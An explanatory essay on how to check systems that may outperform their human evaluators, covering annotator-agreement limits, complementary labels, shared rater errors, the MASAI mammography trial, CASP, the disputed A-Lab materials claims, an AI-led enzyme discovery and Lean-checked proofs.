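An evaluator can show that a model is more accurate than people without knowing the exact accuracy of either, by showing that the model's lowest possible accuracy is higher than the people's highest possible accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives such limits for tasks in which annotators sort items into categories.

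The limit on the annotators comes from how often they agree with each other. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Two annotators with accuracy a therefore agree on at least a² of the items, and a cannot exceed the square root of their agreement. For a larger group, Xu and colleagues show that the average accuracy is at most

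U = √(average agreement over all pairs).

This assumption is usually safe. Xu and colleagues point out in the 2023 version that people tend to be right on the same easy items and wrong on the same hard ones, and that they often share a background.

The limit on the model, L, is just its apparent accuracy against the annotators' majority vote. This can only be a floor under certain conditions, because some of the agreement consists of mistakes that the model and the vote share. The model's true accuracy is

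L − (items on which it repeats the vote's mistake) + (items on which it is right and the vote is wrong),

with both terms as shares of all items. So L is a true floor when the model corrects the vote's mistakes at least as often as it repeats them. To guarantee this, Xu and colleagues assume that where the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. They call the assumption mild, since even random guessing satisfies it.

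Suppose each pair of annotators agrees on 81% of items. Their average accuracy is then at most √0.81 = 90%. If a model agrees with the annotators' vote on 93% of items, its accuracy is at least 93%, so it beats the average annotator.

The proof also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit. With three annotators, the limit becomes √(1/3 + 2/3 × 0.81) = 93.5%, and the model no longer passes. Xu and colleagues report both versions and favour the lower one, which omits self-agreement and gets closer to the strict version as annotators are added. But the lower version can be too low when annotators differ in skill. If one of two annotators is always right and the other is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items, which gives a limit of 77.5%, although their average accuracy is 80%.

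To test the theory on questions with known answers, Xu and colleagues generated 200 images of coloured shapes and paid ten online workers per image to name the most common colour or shape. The workers averaged 83.6% on colours and 54.2% on shapes. Both assumptions held, and the limits fell on the correct side of the true accuracies. Adding workers tightened the limits. The stronger of two models exceeded both versions of U with more than four workers on colours and more than six on shapes.

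They then turned to published results on two collections of English sentences. In one, three annotators had rated how positive each sentence was, on a scale that researchers divide into either two or five grades. In the other, five annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Average annotator at most (strict limit) | Average annotator at most (lower version) | Best model at least |
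|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five grades | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentiment, two grades | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Inference between sentences | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

On two of the three tasks, models from 2020 exceeded even the strict limit. These percentages come from finite samples, so Xu and colleagues calculated a confidence that each model really was ahead. It was 99.99% for the inference model, which had 10,000 test items, and only 62% for the sentiment model, which had 1,821. Both figures use the lower version of the limit. With the strict version, the same formula gives about 70% for inference and no assurance for sentiment.

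"Superhuman" in the title means better than the average annotator. This is a much lower standard than beating the best annotator or the pooled vote, and the annotators on such tasks are generally not specialists.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

There may be no one who can diagnose a difficult medical case, but a cardiologist may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) calls such exclusions complementary labels and shows that an evaluator can calculate a system's accuracy from them alone.

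Each question has K possible answers, each with its own specialist. For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is the correct one. The evaluator learns the correct answer if the specialist says yes, and can otherwise rule out one option. Every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out because the specialist is chosen at random.

The evaluator then counts how often the system chose the excluded option. When the system is right, it never does so, because the excluded option is wrong. When the system is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist excluded that one is 1/(K − 1). If A is the system's accuracy and p is the rate at which it picks the excluded option, then

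p = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and so A = 1 − (K − 1)p.

If the system picks the excluded option on 8% of four-option questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the excluded option. Here q is 92%, so A = 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%.

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so the evaluator needs more of them. In this example, the standard error is 2.6 points with 1,000 exclusions and would be 1.4 with 1,000 full answers. By Yin and colleagues' formula, matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, which is 3.6 times as many here and about 11 times as many with ten options and similar accuracy. In a small sample, the estimate can be negative if a weak system happens to pick the excluded option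 too often.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on small OpenAI models and multiple-choice tests, where they could compare the estimate with the score on the full answer key. With 300 exclusions on a four-option medical exam, the estimate averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the score on the full key. On a general-knowledge test with ten options, the estimate averaged 77.0% and the full-key score 78.0%, but single runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Over five comparisons, estimates that combined exclusions with some full answers were off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for full answers alone and 1.8 for the same number of exclusions alone.

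In the test closest to the intended use, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, as if each industry had its own analyst. The model was bad at this, and the original collection had only 496 reports. Its estimated accuracy was 10.8% from exclusions alone and 19.4% from full answers, and both estimates were very uncertain. On medical abstracts, a larger set with fewer categories, the estimates were 68.8% and 70.4%.

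Yin and colleagues also used exclusions as a training signal. They took two programs that automatically search for good ways to organise a language model's work, and scored them only on exclusions. The programs found arrangements that outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests. The researchers ran each program with the corrected estimate and with the raw rate q, and reported the better result. The correction multiplies random noise by K − 1, and on the hardest test one program did better without the correction, scoring 47.2% against 42.4%.

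In these experiments, a computer rather than a cardiologist or analyst made the exclusions from known answers, so they were always correct and evenly spread over the wrong options. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they do not show how reliably real specialists would rule out wrong options.

The accuracy estimate depends heavily on even spreading. If people choose which option to exclude and pick obviously silly ones, a system that is right 76% of the time might select the excluded option on only 2% of questions, and the formula would put its accuracy at 94%. If they instead exclude the most tempting wrong option, and the system selects it in half of its errors, the rate is 12% and the estimate is 64%. The protocol therefore chooses the excluded option at random.

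### When the system has learned the raters' mistakes

All of these methods assume limits on how the raters' errors overlap, and training a system on people's labels is likely to violate those assumptions. A better formula would not solve the problem, because no calculation that uses only the answers can distinguish a case that everyone got right from one on which everyone made the same mistake.

It is worse when only some of the raters share errors. Take a laboratory test that is right 90% of the time, a doctor who is right 80% of the time, and a system trained on the doctor's labels that is also right 80% of the time. The doctor and the system are both wrong on 18% of cases, so they agree on 96%. The test errs independently and agrees with each of them on 74%. The three-rater formula then gives these results:

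| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 90% | 75% |
| Doctor | 80% | 98% |
| System trained on the doctor | 80% | 98% |

The formula ranks the test last, although it is the most accurate of the three. Because the doctor and the system agree closely, the formula rates both as highly accurate and attributes every disagreement to errors in the test. Dawid and Skene's method would make the same mistake, since it gives more weight to raters who agree with the consensus.

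When two tests share errors, Hui and Walter's method can end up measuring how well they detect something other than the disease. Suppose 30% of patients with a disease have lesions that do not show on an X-ray, and the two tests are a radiologist and a program reading the same X-ray. Each flags 90% of patients with visible lesions and 5% of everyone else, including patients with invisible lesions. The method counts the patients with invisible lesions as healthy and estimates the program's sensitivity at 90%. The program's real sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5%. A second population does not help, because X-rays do not show these lesions there either.

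Xu and colleagues' limits can certify a model that is worse than the average annotator. For example, a large pool of annotators might each be right 95% of the time on most items but only 20% of the time on a misleading tenth of them. Their average accuracy is then 87.5%. With two possible answers per item, pairs of annotators agree on 88.25% of items, so the limit U is about 94%. The majority vote is right on nearly all the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. Out of every 100 items, a model trained on those votes might repeat the majority's answer on the 10 misleading ones and be right on 86 of the other 90. It would agree with the vote on 96% of items, which is above U, so it would pass with a true accuracy of only 86%.

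Their experiment with coloured shapes does not address this case, because the models apparently learned from the image generator's own labels and so could not have picked up the workers' mistakes. But the language models learned from human labels in the same collections that supplied the test. The inference model beat the strict limit by 1.5 points and the lower one by 4. The stricter claim would already fail if the items where the model repeated the vote's mistakes outnumbered those where it corrected them by 1.5% of all items. That seems quite possible, and nobody can check it from agreement figures alone.

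Estimates based on exclusions go wrong in a similar way. The earlier system is right on 76% of four-option questions. Suppose that when it wrongly picks a specialist's option, that specialist is fooled too and says "yes" half the time. The questions where the specialist is fooled move from the exclusions to the set of supposedly correct answers. The system then picks the excluded option on 4.2% of the remaining exclusions, which gives an estimated accuracy of 87.5%.

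One remedy is to add raters whose errors have different causes, as Hui and Walter suggest with their example of an X-ray and a blood test. Adding experts who read the same images helps less, as with the dental X-rays. Even physically unrelated tests can miss the same cases of mild or early disease.

Four or more raters provide more counts than are needed to fit the model, and the extra counts make it possible to test whether the raters' errors overlap. A poor fit can show that two raters err together more than the model allows, but the test cannot detect a mistake that all of them make. If most of the added raters are AI systems trained on similar data, they may only strengthen a false consensus.

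*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model by estimating how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. This deals with one common source of shared errors, that hard cases are hard for everybody. It works when difficulty causes people to disagree, but an item that misleads everyone into the same answer would look easy. Yin and colleagues similarly point to versions of their method for biased or mistaken exclusions, but to correct for a bias, the evaluator needs some way of knowing how large it is.

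The most direct remedy is to verify a few answers independently. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels wherever possible to check their assumptions. But a small set may contain too few of the items that matter, which are those on which the vote is wrong. If the vote is wrong on 10% of items, 200 verified answers will include only about 20 of its mistakes. If a model corrected 12 of them and repeated 8, that would be weak evidence that it tends to correct the vote's mistakes, because a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.

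## Testing against later outcomes and experiments

Later outcomes and experiments can decide between a system and its source experts when neither can be trusted to judge the other. For example, a patient whom one program calls healthy may fall ill a year later, or a crystal that another predicts may fail to form in the furnace. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose a way to use such evidence in medicine when a new test may be better than the accepted reference standard and nothing better exists to score both against. They suggest looking at the consequences of choosing one test over the other instead of trying to estimate accuracy. The evaluator examines the patients on whom the two tests disagree and uses a "fair umpire" to settle each case. The umpire can be the patient's later illness, the response to treatment, exposure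 to a known cause of the disease, or another test.

The umpire can make mistakes, as long as it does better than chance and does not favour either test. Suppose a program and a radiologist disagree about 100 patients, and the program is right about 70 of them. An umpire that is right 80% of the time, whichever side is correct, will agree with the program on 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 patients. The umpire's mistakes reduce the program's lead from 40 patients to 24 but do not reverse it. A second radiologist reading the same X-ray would not be a fair umpire, because they would probably miss whatever the first one missed.

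This resembles discrepant resolution, which also re-examines only the disagreements, but the evaluator draws a more limited conclusion. As with the embolism scans, patients on whom both tests agree don't affect which test is better. The evaluator can therefore learn the difference between the two accuracies from the disagreements, but not how high either one is. If the umpire tosses a coin, each test wins about half the disagreements and neither gains a lead, whereas under discrepant resolution a coin toss inflates a worthless system's score.

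The evaluator runs both tests on the same patients and decides in advance which event will count and how long to wait for it. For a suspected cancer, this might be a tumour diagnosed within two years. Patients whom only the program flagged need the same follow-up as patients whom only the radiologist flagged, and whoever records the outcome should not know which test flagged each patient. Waiting is hard to justify if it means withholding treatment from people who may be ill. The evaluator can instead randomly assign the patients in dispute to treatment or ordinary care. If treatment helps those whom only the program flagged, the program has found something worth treating, even if these patients are healthy by the old standard.

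That last step matters because a more sensitive test often finds milder disease. For example, a test for blood clots in the leg can find more of them by detecting small clots in the calf that would have done no harm. Doctors know that treatment helps patients identified by the old test, because those are the patients who took part in the treatment trials. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, a Cochrane conference abstract, sets out when that evidence applies to the extra patients. Reviewers should ask whether the new test detects a different range of disease, and whether the extra patients' risk from the disease still outweighs the harm of treating it. If nobody knows, those patients may need a separate treatment trial.

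### The MASAI mammography trial

Researchers in Sweden used later illness to compare two ways of running a whole screening programme. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. An earlier paper from the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics*, reports that the program also highlighted suspicious areas.

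The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, often because a woman notices a lump. The readers overlooked some that were visible on the mammogram, and others grew quickly afterwards. A screening method that overlooks more cancers should lead to more interval cancers, and a lump appears whether or not the readers thought the mammogram was clear.

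Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the results in the January 2026 *Lancet* paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Specificity in the table is the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
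| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a method used mainly for a reason other than better results, in this case to reduce radiologists' reading work. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than the rate without it. With a margin of 20%, for instance, the AI-supported method would narrowly pass.

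The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse. It does not establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a ratio of 1, so AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut overstates the result. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% reduction in invasive interval cancers, which calls for the same caution because it is based on even fewer cases.

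Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in sensitivity, for which epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a p-value of 0.031. But this difference is harder to interpret. The trial can only count cancers that somebody eventually found, so sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. The percentages imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it:

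338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, perhaps when they were larger and harder to treat, so finding them early may have been beneficial. Others might never have caused symptoms. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

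Overdiagnosis increases measured sensitivity, because every harmless cancer detected counts as a success. If 65 of the cancers found with AI were harmless and would otherwise have stayed hidden, leaving them out would reduce the sensitivity from 80.5% to 76.9%. Nobody knows the real number, but later screening rounds could help narrow it down. If the AI group goes on to have correspondingly fewer cancers, the program brought diagnoses forward, but if its total stays higher for many years, some of the extra diagnoses were probably unnecessary.

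MASAI also tested radiologists working with a program, and a radiologist read every mammogram. The program's highlights may have drawn their attention to tumours, and a score of 10 may have made them look harder. Either effect would be a good reason to use the program, but the trial doesn't show how the program would do alone. The published rates also don't show who was right when the program and a radiologist disagreed about the same woman. Glasziou and colleagues recommend making that comparison.

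### Blind prediction of protein structures

Some predictions can be checked much faster, because a laboratory has already done the experiment but not published the result. Structural biology has tested predictions this way since 1994, through a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape by experiment can take years. Every two years, the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not published, or will soon determine. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures without knowing which team made each one. No team can adjust its method to fit the answers or report only the proteins on which it did well.

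The main score, GDT, measures how close each amino acid is to its experimental position when the two structures are aligned as closely as possible. The assessors average the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores about 84. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from the company DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92.4. Structural biologists regard predictions that score around 90 as comparable with experimental results.

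Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, and his colleagues had X-ray measurements of a protein from a microbe but had failed for about ten years to work out its shape from them. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, they solved it quickly. They could check the prediction by testing whether the predicted shape accounted for the measurements.

AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and experimenters will never check most of them. Users rely instead on the program's confidence score for each amino acid, which runs from 0 to 100, where above 90 is very high. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). Many matched closely, but about a tenth of the amino acids with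 very high confidence were more than 2 ångströms from their place in the experimental structure. In some proteins, the program had predicted two parts correctly but set them at the wrong angle to each other.

Some of these differences are not mistakes. A protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals, and AlphaFold 2 had no information about other molecules that might have been attached to it. The confidence score is still useful, since errors were much more common where confidence was low. But a chemist designing a drug to fit one pocket of one protein cannot tell from a score of 95 whether the predicted pocket is accurate. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found a more systematic weakness in 2022. For proteins that switch between two shapes, AlphaFold usually predicted only one of them, often with moderate or high confidence.

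When experiments are cheap, a system can be useful even if most of its answers are wrong. The AI company Anthropic asked its Claude models to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs worked over a set of 15 targets. If each design had an independent 20% chance of working, a laboratory that made 20 of them would have about a 99% chance of at least one success. The real chance depends heavily on the target, because the success rate ranged from 90% on some to 0% on others. Anthropic reported these results itself, but two outside laboratories ran the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

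### The A-Lab and the materials that may not have been new

CASP works because the experimenters interpret their own data before they see any prediction. Two announcements about new materials in November 2023 showed why this matters. Google DeepMind said that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified about 380,000 of them as the most stable. On the same day, a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. The group had chosen its targets using stability data from a public database and from DeepMind.

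GNoME proposed structures, which were called "stable" if a standard physics calculation estimated that they had lower energy than any mixture of competing compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is evidence for the method, but these are a very small part of the list. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many entries were minor variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use. DeepMind stood by its claims.

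The A-Lab went further by making its compounds. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in a furnace and measured the product by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared the peaks with those expected from the target. If the product did not match well enough, another program suggested a new recipe.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the software's readings of the peaks. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined Leeman, Liu and colleagues in a full re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

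Their main objection concerns disorder. A predicted compound may contain two metals, each in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a furnace, the metals may instead mix at random over all of those positions. The product has the same composition but is a different material, often one that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues found that two thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds. The diffraction patterns of the two versions can differ by only a few weak peaks.

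The A-Lab's check was therefore less independent of its predictions than it seemed. The calculations assumed that every element had its own place in the structure. For a compound nobody had made, the expected peaks had to come from that same calculated structure. A disordered product could then pass as the ordered target, because the software searched for the target and no one had set it up to check for the disordered alternative. The prediction and the check shared an error, as when a radiologist and a program miss the same tumour, although here the "reference standard" was a physical experiment.

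In reply to Palgrave's early criticisms, Ceder accepted that a person could analyze the diffraction data better, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports. He said the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and he offered new evidence that the A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients. That evidence counts against the charge that the robots had made the wrong mixture, but not against the charge about disorder, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound have the same ingredients.

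The critics have the stronger argument about novelty. The work still supports a narrower claim, that a robotic laboratory can follow its own recipes and often produce a compound with the intended composition. In a more demanding test, chemists would have interpreted the diffraction patterns without knowing the targets, with known disordered compounds among the possible answers.

### A new enzyme system and an earlier discovery

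A laboratory result can also be sound while the claim attached to it goes well beyond what anyone has tested. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave only "high-level direction", asking Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

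About 950 software agents, each running Claude, searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme reverse transcriptase and narrowed them down to 3,500 and then to 20. One agent noticed a string of repeated DNA sequences beside an unusual version of the gene. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's own paper on the work by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes repeated units of about 200 DNA letters next to the enzyme's gene and a partner gene. It reports that an infected cell makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in separate pieces.

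The experiments support the claim that the repeats are active, but they do not show what the system does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" but told the UN Security Council that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results do not demonstrate gene editing, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

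Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had already found the same system. He dated the discovery to 2022 in an interview for elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*. He had not published it, but he had used Claude extensively and shared drafts of his thesis and other material with it. He also disputes the interpretation, saying that the enzymes are retrons, a known type of system that makes DNA from an RNA template, and have nothing in common with CRISPR.

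Mestre says he cannot prove that his work reached the model. He thinks it is more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more, and brought more prior knowledge to it, than "autonomous discovery" suggests. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, also includes his claim that the finding matched his team's work. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that research groups often reach the same result independently. He also pointed out that the people guiding the agents were leading experts in the field.

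If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's earlier finding makes it more likely that the system is real. The finding also weakens the claim that Claude found something no expert knew. Further experiments on the enzyme cannot settle how Claude found it, because the enzyme will behave the same way regardless of who noticed it first. The relevant evidence is the model's training data, the instructions it received and the records of its work. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the odd repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the search, but they cannot rule out that the model's training data included a description of the system.

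This matters to anyone using the discovery to judge what Claude can do next. A model that noticed the repeats unaided may well notice other oddities in sequences that nobody has studied, but one that had already encountered them in a thesis has shown much less. CASP avoids this problem by using unpublished structures. A comparable test for discovery would need a finding that researchers had kept entirely from the model's developer, and Mestre's draft thesis would not have met that condition.

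### Late, altered and missing outcomes

The *Lancet* paper appeared nearly five years after the first women joined MASAI, and the trial had tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A hospital that installs a later version has to assume that the results still apply. A maker can test a new version on the stored mammograms with known outcomes, but that would not show how radiologists respond to it. When a forecast concerns a distant event, people may have to act before there is any outcome to check.

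Measuring effects on rare events requires very large trials. If AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Deaths from breast cancer within a few years of screening are rarer still. A program with no recorded failures may also still make serious errors. If it makes 1,000 decisions without a serious error, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3 in 1,000. At that limit, a program that makes a million decisions a year would make about 3,000 serious errors annually.

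Treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a program predicts that 100 patients will develop a dangerous infection, and 80 of them would without treatment. Their doctors treat all 100 and prevent 60 infections. Only 20 patients fall ill, so the program appears to have been right about 20% of the patients, although 80% would have fallen ill if untreated.

The opposite can happen when people act on a pessimistic prediction. If a program predicts that 100 unconscious patients will never recover, and doctors withdraw life support from all of them, every prediction seems to come true. If 20 of the patients would have recovered, no record will show it. An evaluator can avoid both problems by running the program silently for a while, so that its predictions do not affect anyone's care. A silent trial is hard to defend if the evaluator already has good reason to think the warnings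 would save lives.

A randomised trial handles the problem by comparing outcomes between whole groups of patients, including the effects of treatment. MASAI could therefore test whether screening with AI led to more interval cancers, even though doctors treated every cancer that the screening found. But because they treated them all, no one can tell which of those cancers would have been harmless.

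Some outcomes are never observed because nobody acted on the system's answer. Suppose a program flags 1,000 people as having cancer, doctors take a biopsy from the 400 who look most worrying, and 360 of these turn out to have it. The program was right about 90% of the people biopsied, but its accuracy across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 600 has cancer, to 96%, if all of them do. Taking biopsies from a random sample of the 600 would narrow this range considerably, but it would also put people through a procedure that their doctors had judged unnecessary.

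People whom a program flags often get a biopsy, while those it clears are only followed to see whether they fall ill. Patrick Bossuyt, a clinical epidemiologist, lists using two reference standards in one study among the design faults that can inflate estimates of accuracy. If the program misses a slow-growing cancer that causes no symptoms before the follow-up ends, the evaluator will count the patient as correctly cleared.

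The same gap exists in the sciences. The A-Lab attempted 58 compounds, whereas GNoME's list of the most stable candidates has about 380,000. Chemists also seldom publish failed attempts to make a compound, so a program that predicts which materials are possible learns mostly from successes. If laboratories attempt only the candidates that a program ranks highest, they may learn how often those candidates work, but not how many good materials the program wrongly rejected. To find that out, someone would have to try to make a random selection of the compounds that the program predicts will fail.

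## Machine-checked proofs

A computer can check a mathematical proof without an expert answer key, a later outcome or an experiment. It checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones, which doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. People can therefore verify the proofs of a system that is better at mathematics than they are, provided the proofs are written in a language precise enough for a computer to check.

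Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. Formalisation means translating a definition, theorem or proof from ordinary mathematical language into a language such as Lean. This used to be slow work for specialists, but AI systems now do much of it.

### How Lean checks a proof

The following small theorem, with its proof in Lean, states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

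```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The first line states the theorem, with a real number x, an assumption h, and the conclusion after the colon. The second line states that the cubic equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and `ring`, a program for routine algebra, confirms this by multiplying out. The third line substitutes the factored form. The last line combines three facts: a square is never negative, x + 1 is not negative because x is at least −1, and the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative.

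The theorem also depends on definitions that don't appear in it. Lean and its large shared library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, define the real numbers, powers and ≤ exactly. A research-level theorem usually needs further definitions, such as those of a smooth flow and its energy.

Programs like `ring` can be complicated and may contain bugs, so Lean requires them to produce proofs in elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the result if `ring` made a mistake. Users therefore only have to trust the kernel, and as a precaution they can run a second kernel written by a different programmer.

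A file can pass this check and still contain a gap. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing step while they work on the rest of the proof, and gives only a warning. Authors can also declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, so a careless or dishonest author could declare the hardest part of the argument as an axiom. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any `sorry`, even one in another file. Most formal mathematics uses only three standard axioms, so any others need an explanation. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes such checks and a tool for them called Comparator. Given a trusted copy of the theorem statement, Comparator tests whether the submitted file proves exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms.

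### Why checking is easier than finding

Most people can multiply 83 by 97 in a minute, but finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes much longer. The difference can be far greater for proofs. Suppose a mathematician is looking for a 30-step proof and has 20 plausible moves at each step. There are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences, most of which don't prove the theorem, but checking a finished proof only requires checking its 30 steps.

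However, Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement expresses the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in a report on ten results that OpenAI released in August. This is much less work than reading the proofs. According to noze, readers of those results had twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

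Even a short statement can contain a mistake that changes its meaning. In 2022, a Lean user noticed that one of OpenAI's published examples had "f" where it should have had "g". Polu (2022), replying for OpenAI, agreed that the typo had made the problem much easier and noted that the proof was still valid for the statement as written. In the worst case, a typo makes the assumptions contradict each other. Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

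A Lean check also does not show whether a result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list did not know about. Lean would still have accepted formal proofs of all ten.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, or "blow-up", in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

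The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Under statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. Under statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown, in unlimited space (C) or in a space that repeats periodically (D). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove C and D.

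In its solution, a smooth force sets a still fluid in motion. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction in the equations become enormous, and the hard part is making them cancel almost exactly so that the remaining force is smooth.

OpenAI began the search on 1 September with an unreleased model, giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. The company then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. A weaker model, GPT-6 Astra,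 took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. OpenAI published the Lean files along with a 166-page paper in ordinary mathematical language.

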